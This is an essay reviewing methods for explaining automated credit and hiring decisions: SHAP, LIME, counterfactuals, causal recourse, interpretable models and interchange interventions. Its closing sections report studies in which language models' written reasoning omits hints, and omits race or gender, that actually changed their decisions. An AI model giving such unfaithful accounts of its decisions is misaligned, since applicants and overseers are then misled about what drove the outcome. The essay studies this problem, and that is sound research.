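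The theorem concerns worst-case models, whereas lenders train their models on data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approvals, and checked 20 cases per network. In almost all the experiments, SHAP performed about as well as guessing, both at identifying which way to change an input and at detecting whether the input mattered locally. LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. The samples were small, but the results suggest that the problem is not limited to contrived models.

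They also point to the simpler method of changing the input and running the model again. In one of their examples with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of cases where the model is sensitive to a small change, without false alarms, as long as the output cannot change too quickly. A lender or an authority can easily do this, but an applicant who has only the letter cannot.

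In a 2023 paper, Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved a related result about recourse. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise it as showing that methods whose numbers change continuously with the applicant's data can fail near points where the best direction of change switches. Suppose a model approves people with debts below 10 or above 30 and refuses everyone in between. Someone with a debt of 19 would need a smaller change to get approved by owing less, while someone with a debt of 21 would need a smaller change by owing more. If the attribution changes smoothly from one sign to the other, it must pass through zero, and a person at that point would be told that their debt did not matter. If it jumps, two nearly identical people get opposite advice. So a regulator cannot demand both stability and useful directions for every applicant and every model. Rule A avoids this conflict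 because more income and more savings always help.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use a weaker test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs for other people that was still possible given the applicant's own result. Interventional SHAP fails even this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and giving the applicant any finite number of other people's explanations doesn't help. The method passes if the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth.

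SHAP can also fail for additive models, even though it recovers each input's contribution exactly in that case. Under Rule A, the applicant could work out the value of a thousand euros because they knew that savings affected the score linearly. If the contribution of savings can instead jump up and down without limit, the applicant can't use the fact that savings of 5 lowered the score by 8 points to infer the effect of savings of 6, or of any other amount.

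Counterfactuals have one advantage over feature attributions. If a lender guarantees that a counterfactual is the approved application nearest to the applicant's own, the applicant knows that any closer application would be refused, however complex the model is. But lenders often cannot give this guarantee for complex models.

These results concern what follows with certainty from the explanation. An applicant may reasonably suppose that a bank does not use a highly irregular model, but Günther and colleagues leave merely probable inferences to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints. For decisions about people, they want the provider to add the missing information. In their work on explanation cards, they suggest telling the recipient of a SHAP explanation how stable it is and whether interactions between inputs are too strong to connect the explanation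 to the prediction.

### Tests on credit data

The most detailed test for adverse action notices comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, working with researchers at Stanford. Blattner and colleagues used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build several models for credit card lending. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), these ranged from a logistic regression (essentially a weighted sum) with more than forty inputs to a neural network trained on several hundred. The team set the cut-off for refusal at a 10 percent chance of default and selected 3,000 people whom one of the complex models placed above it. Five companies that sell explanation tools then named four reasons for each refusal, and the team added four open-source tools to the comparison.

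Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named inputs. If the model approved that person, something else must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and counted how many applicants moved below the cut-off. The table gives averages, with four randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

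| Source of the four reasons | Complex models: similar person approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: similar person approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful inputs | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, SHAP clearly found inputs that mattered, while LIME was little better than chance. This result depended on how the tools ranked inputs, a setting that an applicant would never see. The SHAP tools in the table selected the inputs that raised the predicted risk most. Two others ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction and did worse on complex models. A tool that ignores direction can also list something that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

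The first test is weaker than it looks, because an input the model ignores could pass if it correlates with inputs the model uses. The second test is better evidence, and in it the inputs named by the SHAP tools in the table also beat the inputs most closely correlated with them. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' results, because picking four important inputs out of hundreds is easier than predicting how the model will respond to a small change in one of them.

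Even so, the complex models would still have refused at least 85 percent of the rejected applicants after the changes, whichever tool had chosen the reasons. When a model has hundreds of inputs, each one counts for little. Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to find realistic ways for each person to qualify within a year. For the logistic regression, the tools suggested an average of about 8 changes per person, which would have got 80 percent approved. For the neural network, they suggested 137 changes, far more than four reasons can convey, and these would have got 27 percent approved.

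The study's researchers could not test the wording that applicants receive in notices, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs. Their models were also less refined than those lenders use.

Cheon and colleagues tested directly whether the inputs in a notice could have changed the outcome. They define an input's responsiveness score as the proportion of feasible changes to that input that would lead to approval. Suppose our applicant's savings could be any whole number of thousands from 0 to 25. Of the 25 possible changes, 16 would lead to approval under Rule A, so savings has a score of 0.64. Under Rule B, both inputs score zero. Unlike the Shapley values of the decision, the scores distinguish the two rules. But they too depend on a hidden choice, the range of changes treated as feasible. Raising the maximum to 50 would increase the score for savings under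 Rule A to 0.82 without making it any easier to save.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and used SHAP to identify four inputs for each refused person. These are the results for logistic regression, as percentages of the people refused.

| Dataset | One change could lead to approval | SHAP named at least one such input | Same, with SHAP limited to inputs people can change |
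|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 41% | 23% | 30% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74% | 0% | 35% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 72% | 53% | 67% |

In the home-equity data, 77 percent of the SHAP explanations contained nothing that could have changed the outcome by itself. That figure overstates SHAP's failure, because no single change would have helped 59 percent of these people, and 22 percent could not have qualified through any combination of changes. The German result is harder to excuse. People could change only 9 of the 36 inputs, and SHAP never picked one that would have been enough to change the outcome.

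Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to linear models like these. The failure has a simpler cause, which is that SHAP measures how far an applicant is from a group, not what the applicant can change or whether the change would be enough.

Naming the right input may not be enough either. In another experiment, Cheon and colleagues used a more complex model and found an applicant who was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved the applicant at 66 percent but not at 55. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have qualified only by earning at least 581 less. Regulation B would let the lender give the reason as just "income", and almost anyone would assume that the applicant needed to earn more.

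Cheon and colleagues propose listing only responsive inputs. If a person's result cannot change, they would withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. Notices would then give better advice, but they could not replace the principal reasons. Regulation B does not let a lender omit a main factor merely because the applicant cannot change it. Under Rule B, the lender would have no reasons to list, although income and savings were both grounds for refusal. Such a notice could also hide a penalty for age, as could counterfactuals limited to what people can change.

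### The case for attributions

Attributions suit American law, which requires lenders to tell applicants what counted most against them. SHAP extends Regulation B's comparison with an average to models that don't assign points, and its results fit the standard reasons lenders already use. A model may contain separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Because the shares add up, a lender can combine them under "mortgage delinquency", which an applicant is more likely to understand than three technical variables. Blattner and colleagues found that grouping inputs this way also removed much of the disagreement between the better tools.

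Attributions are more useful to developers than to applicants. If a surprising input ranks highest, developers can look at the data, change the input and run the model again. A misleading attribution wastes some of their time, but an applicant may spend a year acting on it.

A lender can also make attributions more reliable by restricting the model. If each input contributes separately to the score, and its contribution rises or falls steadily, the Shapley values are exact. The applicant can then draw sound conclusions from them, provided the lender also discloses the numbers and the reference group. But a model this simple can be written as a points table, so the lender could instead print the table and the cut-off, which require no reference group.

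## Causal models of the applicant's circumstances

Even when a lender publishes its points table and cut-off, the applicant still has to work out how to gain the missing points. Under Rule A, our applicant can calculate that an income of 50 would have been enough. But few people can earn €10,000 more without changing anything else in their lives, and the rule contains no information about what else would change.

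Karimi and colleagues conclude that advice should name an intervention in the world rather than an edit to the application form. An edit changes one figure and leaves the others alone, but a raise also affects whatever depends on income, such as the savings of the person in their example, who saved 30 percent of any income. Karimi and colleagues prove that someone who makes the changes in a counterfactual explanation can be sure of ending up with the figures it gives only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise the person would have to prevent the side effects, for instance by spending the whole raise so that their savings stay the same.

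### Infer, intervene, predict

To work out what an action would do, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how its causes produce it. Our applicant needs only one equation, with amounts in thousands of euros:

savings = 0.25 × income + u

The equation describes the effect of income on savings, not the reverse. Earning more raises savings, but a gift of money that raises savings doesn't raise income. The remainder u covers everything else that affects this person's savings, such as rent, children and habits.

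Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The lender first infers the remainder from the applicant's actual figures. An income of 40 would by itself give savings of 10, and the applicant has 5, so u is −5. The lender then intervenes, setting income to a new value and leaving u as it is. Finally, it predicts savings from the new income and puts both figures into Rule A:

score = income + 2 × (0.25 × income − 5) = 1.5 × income − 10

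The score reaches 60 at an income of about 46.7 and savings of about 6.7. The plain counterfactual, an income of 50, is true of the rule, but the applicant needs a raise of about €6,700 rather than €10,000. The other counterfactual, savings of 10, needs no correction because savings don't affect income in this model.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky, using features from a German credit dataset. They measured effort by the size of the changes relative to each feature's range. Plain advice took 39 percent more effort than causal advice on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The plain advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the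 loan to 22 months. These savings in effort depend on the accuracy of the equations, which the researchers estimated by linear regression, and nobody followed the advice in practice.

### When the advice falls short

Side effects can also work against the applicant. For example, a new job resets the length of employment. Suppose the lender changes Rule A to add two points for each year in the current job and raises the cut-off to 70. Our applicant has been in the same job for five years.

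| | Income | Savings | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 40 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Plain counterfactual | 50 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Raise from the present employer | 46.7 | 6.7 | 5 | 70 |
| New job at the advised income | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | 65 |
| New job that pays enough | 53.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 70 |

An applicant who takes a new job paying 50 has done what the lender seemed to suggest, and has saved more than it asked, but is still five points short. Someone who can get a raise could qualify with an income below 50, while someone who has to change employer would need more.

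A lender could not detect this problem from the savings equation alone. Karimi and colleagues treat each action as a change to a single feature, although they acknowledge that a real action can change several. Besides equations linking the entries on its application form, a lender would therefore need a list of things people actually do and the effects of each.

In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) give a case in which higher spending offsets part of a raise. A lender requires income to exceed spending by 1, and an applicant falls short by 0.5. The simple advice is to earn 0.5 more, which works only if spending stays the same. If the applicant spends a fraction α of any extra income, the raise has to be 0.5 / (1 − α). Someone who spends half of it needs a raise of 1, and no raise is enough for someone who spends all of it.

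### When nobody knows the equations

The running example assumes that our applicant saves a quarter of any raise. A real lender would have to estimate that fraction, and Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that an estimate can't in general guarantee that the advice will work. If the action affects other features, a guarantee requires the true equations, which no amount or type of data is certain to reveal.

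An example from Plečko and colleagues shows why. Imagine a training course that raises people's average score on a test from 0 to 1, where 1 is the pass mark. In one world, the course adds a point to everybody's score. In another, it also reverses people's positions, so that someone half a point above the old average ends up half a point below the new one. If scores are spread symmetrically around the average, both worlds produce the same distribution of scores with and without the course, so even a randomised experiment can't tell them apart. But a person who starts at 0.5 would pass with 1.5 in the first world and fail with 0.5 in the second. A complete reversal is far-fetched, but the example rules out a general guarantee.

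Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore aim for advice that will probably work. One of their methods averages over many equations that fit the data, and accepts an action only if the expected score clears the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The other estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action doesn't affect, instead of inferring the individual's remainder. This requires no assumption about the form of the equations. Both methods still require a correct causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect) and assume that no hidden factor influences more than one feature.

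The researchers tested the methods on artificial loan applicants generated from equations they had written, so they knew the true equations. The table shows how often the advice would have led to approval under those equations. Effort is the size of the changes as a percentage of each feature's range.

| Basis of the advice | Logistic regression | Effort, logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
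|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Single estimate, straight-line equations | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 94% |
| Single estimate, flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 100% |

The single estimates probably failed so often with logistic regression because the advice that takes the least effort leaves no margin for errors in the equations. The other methods succeed by recommending changes that take more effort. Advice based on similar people, for example, took 50% more effort than advice based on the true equations.

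An average can also mislead applicants who differ from it. Applicants to the Rule A lender have an average income of 52 and average savings of 9, so their average remainder is −4. An income of 45.3 would be enough for a person with that remainder. Our applicant, who saves slightly less than others on the same income, would score only 58 at that income. A safety margin would protect them but would require more of everyone else.

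All of this assumes the causal graph is known. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* that several graphs usually fit the same data equally well. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either assumption fails under the other, but a somewhat harder one, changing both savings and debt, works under both.

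Requiring advice to work under every plausible graph can leave many people with no advice. In a simulation with 20 linked features and 1,000 refused people, Li and colleagues found such advice for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When they required success under only 80 percent of the graphs, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for 184. All 436 recommendations had passed the method's own check, which tested them against the estimated equations rather than the true ones. A lender relying on such a check in good faith could therefore give advice that fails more often than it works.

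Li and colleagues also simulated loan applicants. With four candidate graphs, they could advise 94 percent of applicants if the advice could include saving more, but only 20 percent if it could not. With eight candidate graphs and no option to save more, the share fell to 2 percent. They estimated the equations from only 128 people. A lender would have far more data, which would improve the estimates, but more records of the same kind can't show which of several equally well-fitting graphs is true.

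Even with the true graph and equations, a lender could not treat a counterfactual as a forecast of the applicant's next application. Our applicant's remainder of −5 may reflect lasting habits, or a car repair that happened to fall this year. Plečko and colleagues separate the part of the remainder that stays with a person from the part that changes between applications. In their example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1, and would have scored exactly 1 by attending office hours. The student's ability will be the same at the next attempt, but stress and sleep may not be, so the chance of passing after office hours is only one half. A lender can't learn from ordinary applications how much of the remainder lasts. It could learn this from people who reapply after a refusal, though they may differ from those who give up.

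### Being accepted and becoming creditworthy

A person can win approval without becoming any more likely to repay. Suppose our applicant borrows €5,000 from a parent and leaves it in a savings account. Their score rises to 60 and the lender approves the loan, although they now have another debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera mention borrowing from family as one way to raise a bank balance. Their causal model covers how the applicant's features affect one another, but leaves out how those features affect repayment.

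König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, add the outcome the lender is trying to predict to the causal model. They recommend only actions likely to improve that outcome, which rules out changing features that merely accompany good outcomes. In one of their simulations, an employer predicts programmers' skill partly from their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Plain counterfactuals and ordinary causal methods recommended that every rejected applicant polish their profile, for instance by recording more code changes. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

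In all three simulations where such gaming was possible, almost nobody who followed the other two kinds of advice improved. Following that advice was also unlikely to lead to acceptance by a different model that fitted the same data about equally well, so routine retraining could make the advice worthless. Improvement-focused advice almost always still worked when the model changed, but following it took more effort. These results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues admit is rarely available.

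They also prove that improvement leads to acceptance, up to a point. Let γ be the probability that a person will have the good outcome after acting, and t the probability that the lender requires. If the lender's predictions remain accurate after people act, the chance of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the guaranteed chance of approval is 0.9. But lenders usually demand much more than an even chance of repayment. If a lender refuses anyone with more than a 10 percent risk of default, as in FinRegLab's study, t is 0.9, and an applicant who becomes 95 percent likely to repay is guaranteed only a 50 percent chance of approval.

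Gaming affects the lender and later applicants too. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. If enough people do this, the score becomes a worse guide to repayment, the lender retrains its model, and the old advice stops working. In simulations on artificial loan data and on records of 30,000 card clients in Taiwan, models that allowed for people's responses made smaller errors than one that ignored them, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. In the loan data, repeated full retraining never settled on a stable model when responses were strongest.

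The simulated people all did exactly what a formula prescribed, and the causal graph was the researchers' assumption. The results therefore give lenders a reason to worry about gaming, but they don't show how common it is among real borrowers.

The worry about gaming is also a poor reason to withhold an explanation. If GitHub activity counted against a programmer, a faithful explanation has to include it, even though anyone can inflate it. König and colleagues accept this, and suggest also giving other explanations to people who want to contest a decision. They add that gaming may be justified when the predictor does something morally questionable.

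### Should the law require causal advice?

If the law required lenders to give causal advice, somebody would have to supply the causal graph. The lender is the obvious choice, but its records mostly describe people when they apply, not what they do with a raise afterwards. A supervisor could publish a standard graph, which would at least stop each lender from choosing the one that suited it, but that graph would describe people in general, and good advice depends on the particular household. Only a few links need no estimate. For example, an applicant who uses savings to pay off card debt reduces both by the same amount, and one who waits two years will be two years older. A regulator could reasonably expect lenders to get these links right.

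Verifying the advice would be harder still. An authority can check a plain counterfactual by running the lender's model. To check causal advice, it would have to follow people who took the advice, perhaps for years, and compare them with similar people who did not. The experiments above have success rates only because the researchers wrote the true equations themselves.

It is also hard to decide whether the lender should be liable when its advice fails. Suppose the lender tells our applicant to get a raise to 46.7. The applicant does so but spends the extra money, scores 56.7 and is refused again. The lender may say that the applicant should have saved some of it, and the applicant may answer that nobody said so. If the lender had to pay for failed advice, it would in effect be insuring the applicant's household budget. It would probably ask more of applicants than necessary or stop advising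 them. Without liability, the lender could give careless advice without losing anything, and the applicant would lose the time and effort spent following it.

König and colleagues see a similar dilemma in guarantees. A guarantee for advice that doesn't improve the applicant's prospects of repaying is "a binding commitment to misclassification", while advice without a guarantee is worth less to them. The contractual promise that Wachter and colleagues proposed avoids part of the problem because it concerns figures rather than actions. A lender can promise to approve anyone who reaches an income of 46.7 and savings of 6.7 without knowing how the applicant reached those figures. But it would still have to honour the promise if the applicant had borrowed the savings.

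A duty to explain a past decision does not seem to include predicting the future. Suppose two people each apply with an income of 40 and savings of 5. One saves a quarter of any raise and the other saves none. The Rule A lender refuses both for the same reason, so a faithful explanation is the same for both. But the saver would need an income of 46.7 to be approved, and the other would need 50. That difference comes from their saving habits, which played no part in the decision. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so neither covers how an applicant would use a raise.

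There is a reasonable case for going further. Congress wanted refused applicants to learn something useful, and a person who needs a loan may care more about the next application than the last one. Karimi and colleagues also point out that using plain counterfactuals as advice makes a causal assumption, because it treats the features as independent of one another. But a lender can avoid that assumption by wording the explanation carefully. "We would have approved your application in March if your savings had been €10,000 and everything else had been the same" is true whatever the applicant's circumstances, whereas "Save another €5,000 and you will get the loan" is a prediction. A lender that makes such a prediction should have evidence that people who follow the advice succeed.

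## Causal models of the decision system

What happens inside a lender's model plays a part in a refusal, while the applicant's saving habits do not. A regulator could therefore ask for a causal model of the system itself, showing the steps by which it turns an application into a score. For some systems the lender only has to print a formula, but for a large neural network someone has to work out the steps by experiment.

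### Models that people can read

Rule A's formula is also its mechanism, so an applicant who has the formula, the cut-off and their own figures can recompute the 50 points and work out what any other figures would have scored. Rule B, a short list of conditions, is another kind of interpretable model. Additive models are more flexible than Rule A because each input has a curve instead of a fixed weight. For example, the first €5,000 of savings might add 15 points and the next €5,000 only 3. The score is still a sum, so the lender can draw each curve and mark the applicant's place on it.

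Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people, rather than explain opaque models afterwards. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and an applicant cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

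This is a strong argument against explanations that approximate the model, such as LIME's. It does not apply to a counterfactual that the lender computes on the model itself, which is accurate but incomplete. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for other reasons, mainly that the smallest change that would alter the decision differs from person to person, and that counterfactuals don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts outside its data.

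Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's inference was unsound whether or not COMPAS uses race. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, an approximation hid the original model's use of race. ProPublica's approximation may have made the opposite error, indicating that COMPAS used race when it did not.

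COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff have a 1 percent chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the others, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that a computer found by searching for the best short list of rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models were about equally accurate. The three-rule model may be unfair because it counts being male against an 18-year-old, but anyone can see that it does so and object.

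A model can also be unreadable just because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if the company published it.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the usual defence of opaque models, that they predict better, a myth for data in tables of meaningful columns, which includes most credit applications. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model Rudin helped build won one of the prizes.

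Rudin also suggests that model multiplicity makes this common. If the set of almost equally accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin offers this as a hypothesis, so a lender has reason to look for such a model but no guarantee of finding one. But models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals, so a lender that switches to an interpretable model may well refuse different people.

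More recent tests cover many datasets but are not specific to credit. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a defaulter) above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Method | Can people read the model? | Average AUC |
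|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, as a set of curves | 0.9188 |
| LightGBM | No | 0.9174 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.9168 |
| RuleFit | Yes, if the list of rules is short | 0.9118 |
| The paper's two compact models | Yes | 0.9105 and 0.9048 |

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that may also include curves for pairs of inputs. It came first, ahead of two widely used methods that combine many decision trees. But its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. Judging by the averages, LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real ones. The paper's own compact models trailed the top three by 0.006 to 0.014.

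*XNNTab* (2025) is less favourable to the established interpretable methods. It introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat the older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, although logistic regression matched it on one. XGBoost was slightly better than the new network on three datasets. The 2026 comparison's figures deserve somewhat more weight, because it ranked its own models last, whereas XNNTab's developers had an interest in their method doing well.

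*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and finds that those designed to produce very small models take significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models need more computing and more skilled staff, but thinks both cost less than a flawed decision.

For ordinary credit data, then, interpretable models seem to lose only a little accuracy, and sometimes none. But the most accurate ones are not the easiest to read. An applicant can follow three rules or a points table with ten rows. An expert can understand an additive model with several hundred curves, but it would mean little to most of the applicants who are refused.

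### Experiments inside a neural network

Interpretable models are harder to build when the application is a CV or a letter rather than a row of figures. Organisations often use neural networks for these. The owner of a network can list its every weight and calculation, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense we know all the low-level causal facts about it. We still lack a simpler account that is true of the network. Their theory defines when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one, and the main test is an experiment called an interchange intervention.

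Suppose a lender has trained a neural network whose scores match Rule A for every applicant. A researcher suspects that the network first doubles the savings, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the income. The researcher runs the network on someone with an income of 55 and savings of 12, and records the values of those neurons, which should represent 24. The researcher then runs the network on our applicant, whose income is 40 and savings 5, but overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, the score will be 40 + 24 = 64 instead of 50.

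The researcher repeats this with many pairs of applicants. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network does what the hypothesis predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network when this accuracy is 100 percent, and an approximate one when it is lower.

The swap can distinguish between mechanisms that no test of inputs and outputs could. Another network might add income and savings, then add the savings again. It would give every applicant the same score as the first network, but its neurons would hold 67 for the other person, and swapping that value into our applicant's run would produce 67 + 5 = 72.

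The applicant has no reason to care which of these networks the lender uses, because both follow Rule A. Internal steps matter to a refused person mainly when one of them represents something legally relevant. Suppose a network that reads whole application files gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes. It may have learned something about house prices, or it may be inferring ethnicity. If names and postcodes affect the score through the same internal variable, that is evidence that the network is inferring ethnicity.

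The theory also helps show why the most detailed causal explanation is not always the best one. Geiger and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, giving crimson as the cause would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, a Rule B lender that gives "income of 40" as a cause of refusal should instead give "income below 50".

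### What a successful swap establishes

An interchange intervention is better evidence than a correlation between neurons and a fact about applicants, because the researcher changes the neurons and observes the effect. But the accuracy figure depends on which swaps the researcher tries and how they measure the errors. An average of 95 percent could hide a group, such as people with no savings, for whom the hypothesis always fails. Geiger and colleagues mention a measure that uses the largest error instead of an average. That measure would better suit a duty owed to each individual, though it would be much harder to satisfy.

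Several mechanisms can also fit the same results. In the earlier example, half the applicants have savings of 5 and an old car, and half have savings of 13 and a new one. A researcher who swaps neurons only between these applicants cannot tell whether the neurons represent the savings or the car, because both hypotheses predict the same result for every such swap. To tell them apart, the researcher has to test invented applicants, such as one with savings of 13 and an old car.

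Researchers can also choose how to describe a system's internal variables. Geiger and colleagues construct a small system that checks whether two conditions both hold. Each of its two internal variables mixes the two conditions, so neither has a simple meaning. Combining these variables in different ways gives new variables that each match one condition exactly. Both descriptions of the system are correct. This freedom is useful because networks often spread one concept over many neurons, but the more combinations a researcher can try, the more likely they are to find one that passes the test by luck.

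*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that an automated search for such combinations has made these experiments practical on large language models. Even so, a high accuracy figure concerns one hypothesis about one task, and does not measure how much of the model's behaviour anyone can explain. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) states that even developers largely cannot understand the internal workings of large language models. Research is moving fast, so that assessment may soon be too pessimistic. For now, a regulator can reasonably hope for evidence about a particular factor in a particular kind of decision, but not for a full account of how a large model reached one refusal.

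### The reasons a language model writes

An employer can get an explanation more easily from a language model, by asking it to explain its decision or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Both are in plain English and cost almost nothing. But the model produces them in much the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what caused the decision.

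Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by adding something to a question that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert systematically influenced models, but the models never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones.

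Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time. A model's family and training affected this rate more than its size did. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

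Another of Young's results matters more for notices. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. An employer that copies the final answer into a rejection letter would therefore be using the less reliable text.

### Bias that the stated reasons left out

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on job applications, which are very different from exam questions with planted hints. The models decided whether to interview each candidate. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed only the details that signalled whether a candidate was Black or white, male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

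With a simple prompt, interview rates for the groups were almost equal. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men in every model that showed a gap. Asking three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective.

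The stated reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks checked them with a keyword search and another language model, and looked especially closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Race or gender was a but-for cause of those decisions, but none of the reasoning mentioned it. A rejected candidate who received that reasoning would have learned about some ordinary weakness in their CV.

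Karvonen and Marks then intervened inside four open models. They ran each model on a separate set of invented texts and averaged its internal activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations vary with race or gender. During the hiring task, they replaced each activation v with

v − (v · u − b) × u

where u has length one, v · u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every candidate has the same position, b, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. The gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them.

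The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names. These CVs instead listed membership in an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The edit used a direction that Karvonen and Marks had found from other signals of race, and it removed most of the gap. This suggests that the model was inferring race from the college rather than responding to the college's prestige or location.

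The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7 percentage points, although two of the models lost less than half a point. The hiring task was also simplified, with no detailed job descriptions. The two main results come from different models, since the researchers examined the stated reasons of commercial models but could edit only open ones. The experiment is still good evidence that the internal direction affected the decisions, but it does not explain why a model rejected any particular candidate.

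*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for factors that models leave out of their reasoning and extended it to loans. One language model proposed factors that might matter and rewrote each application with the factor present and absent. The researchers then counted how often the decision changed. They reported a factor if its effect was statistically significant and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the changed decisions. They tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications.

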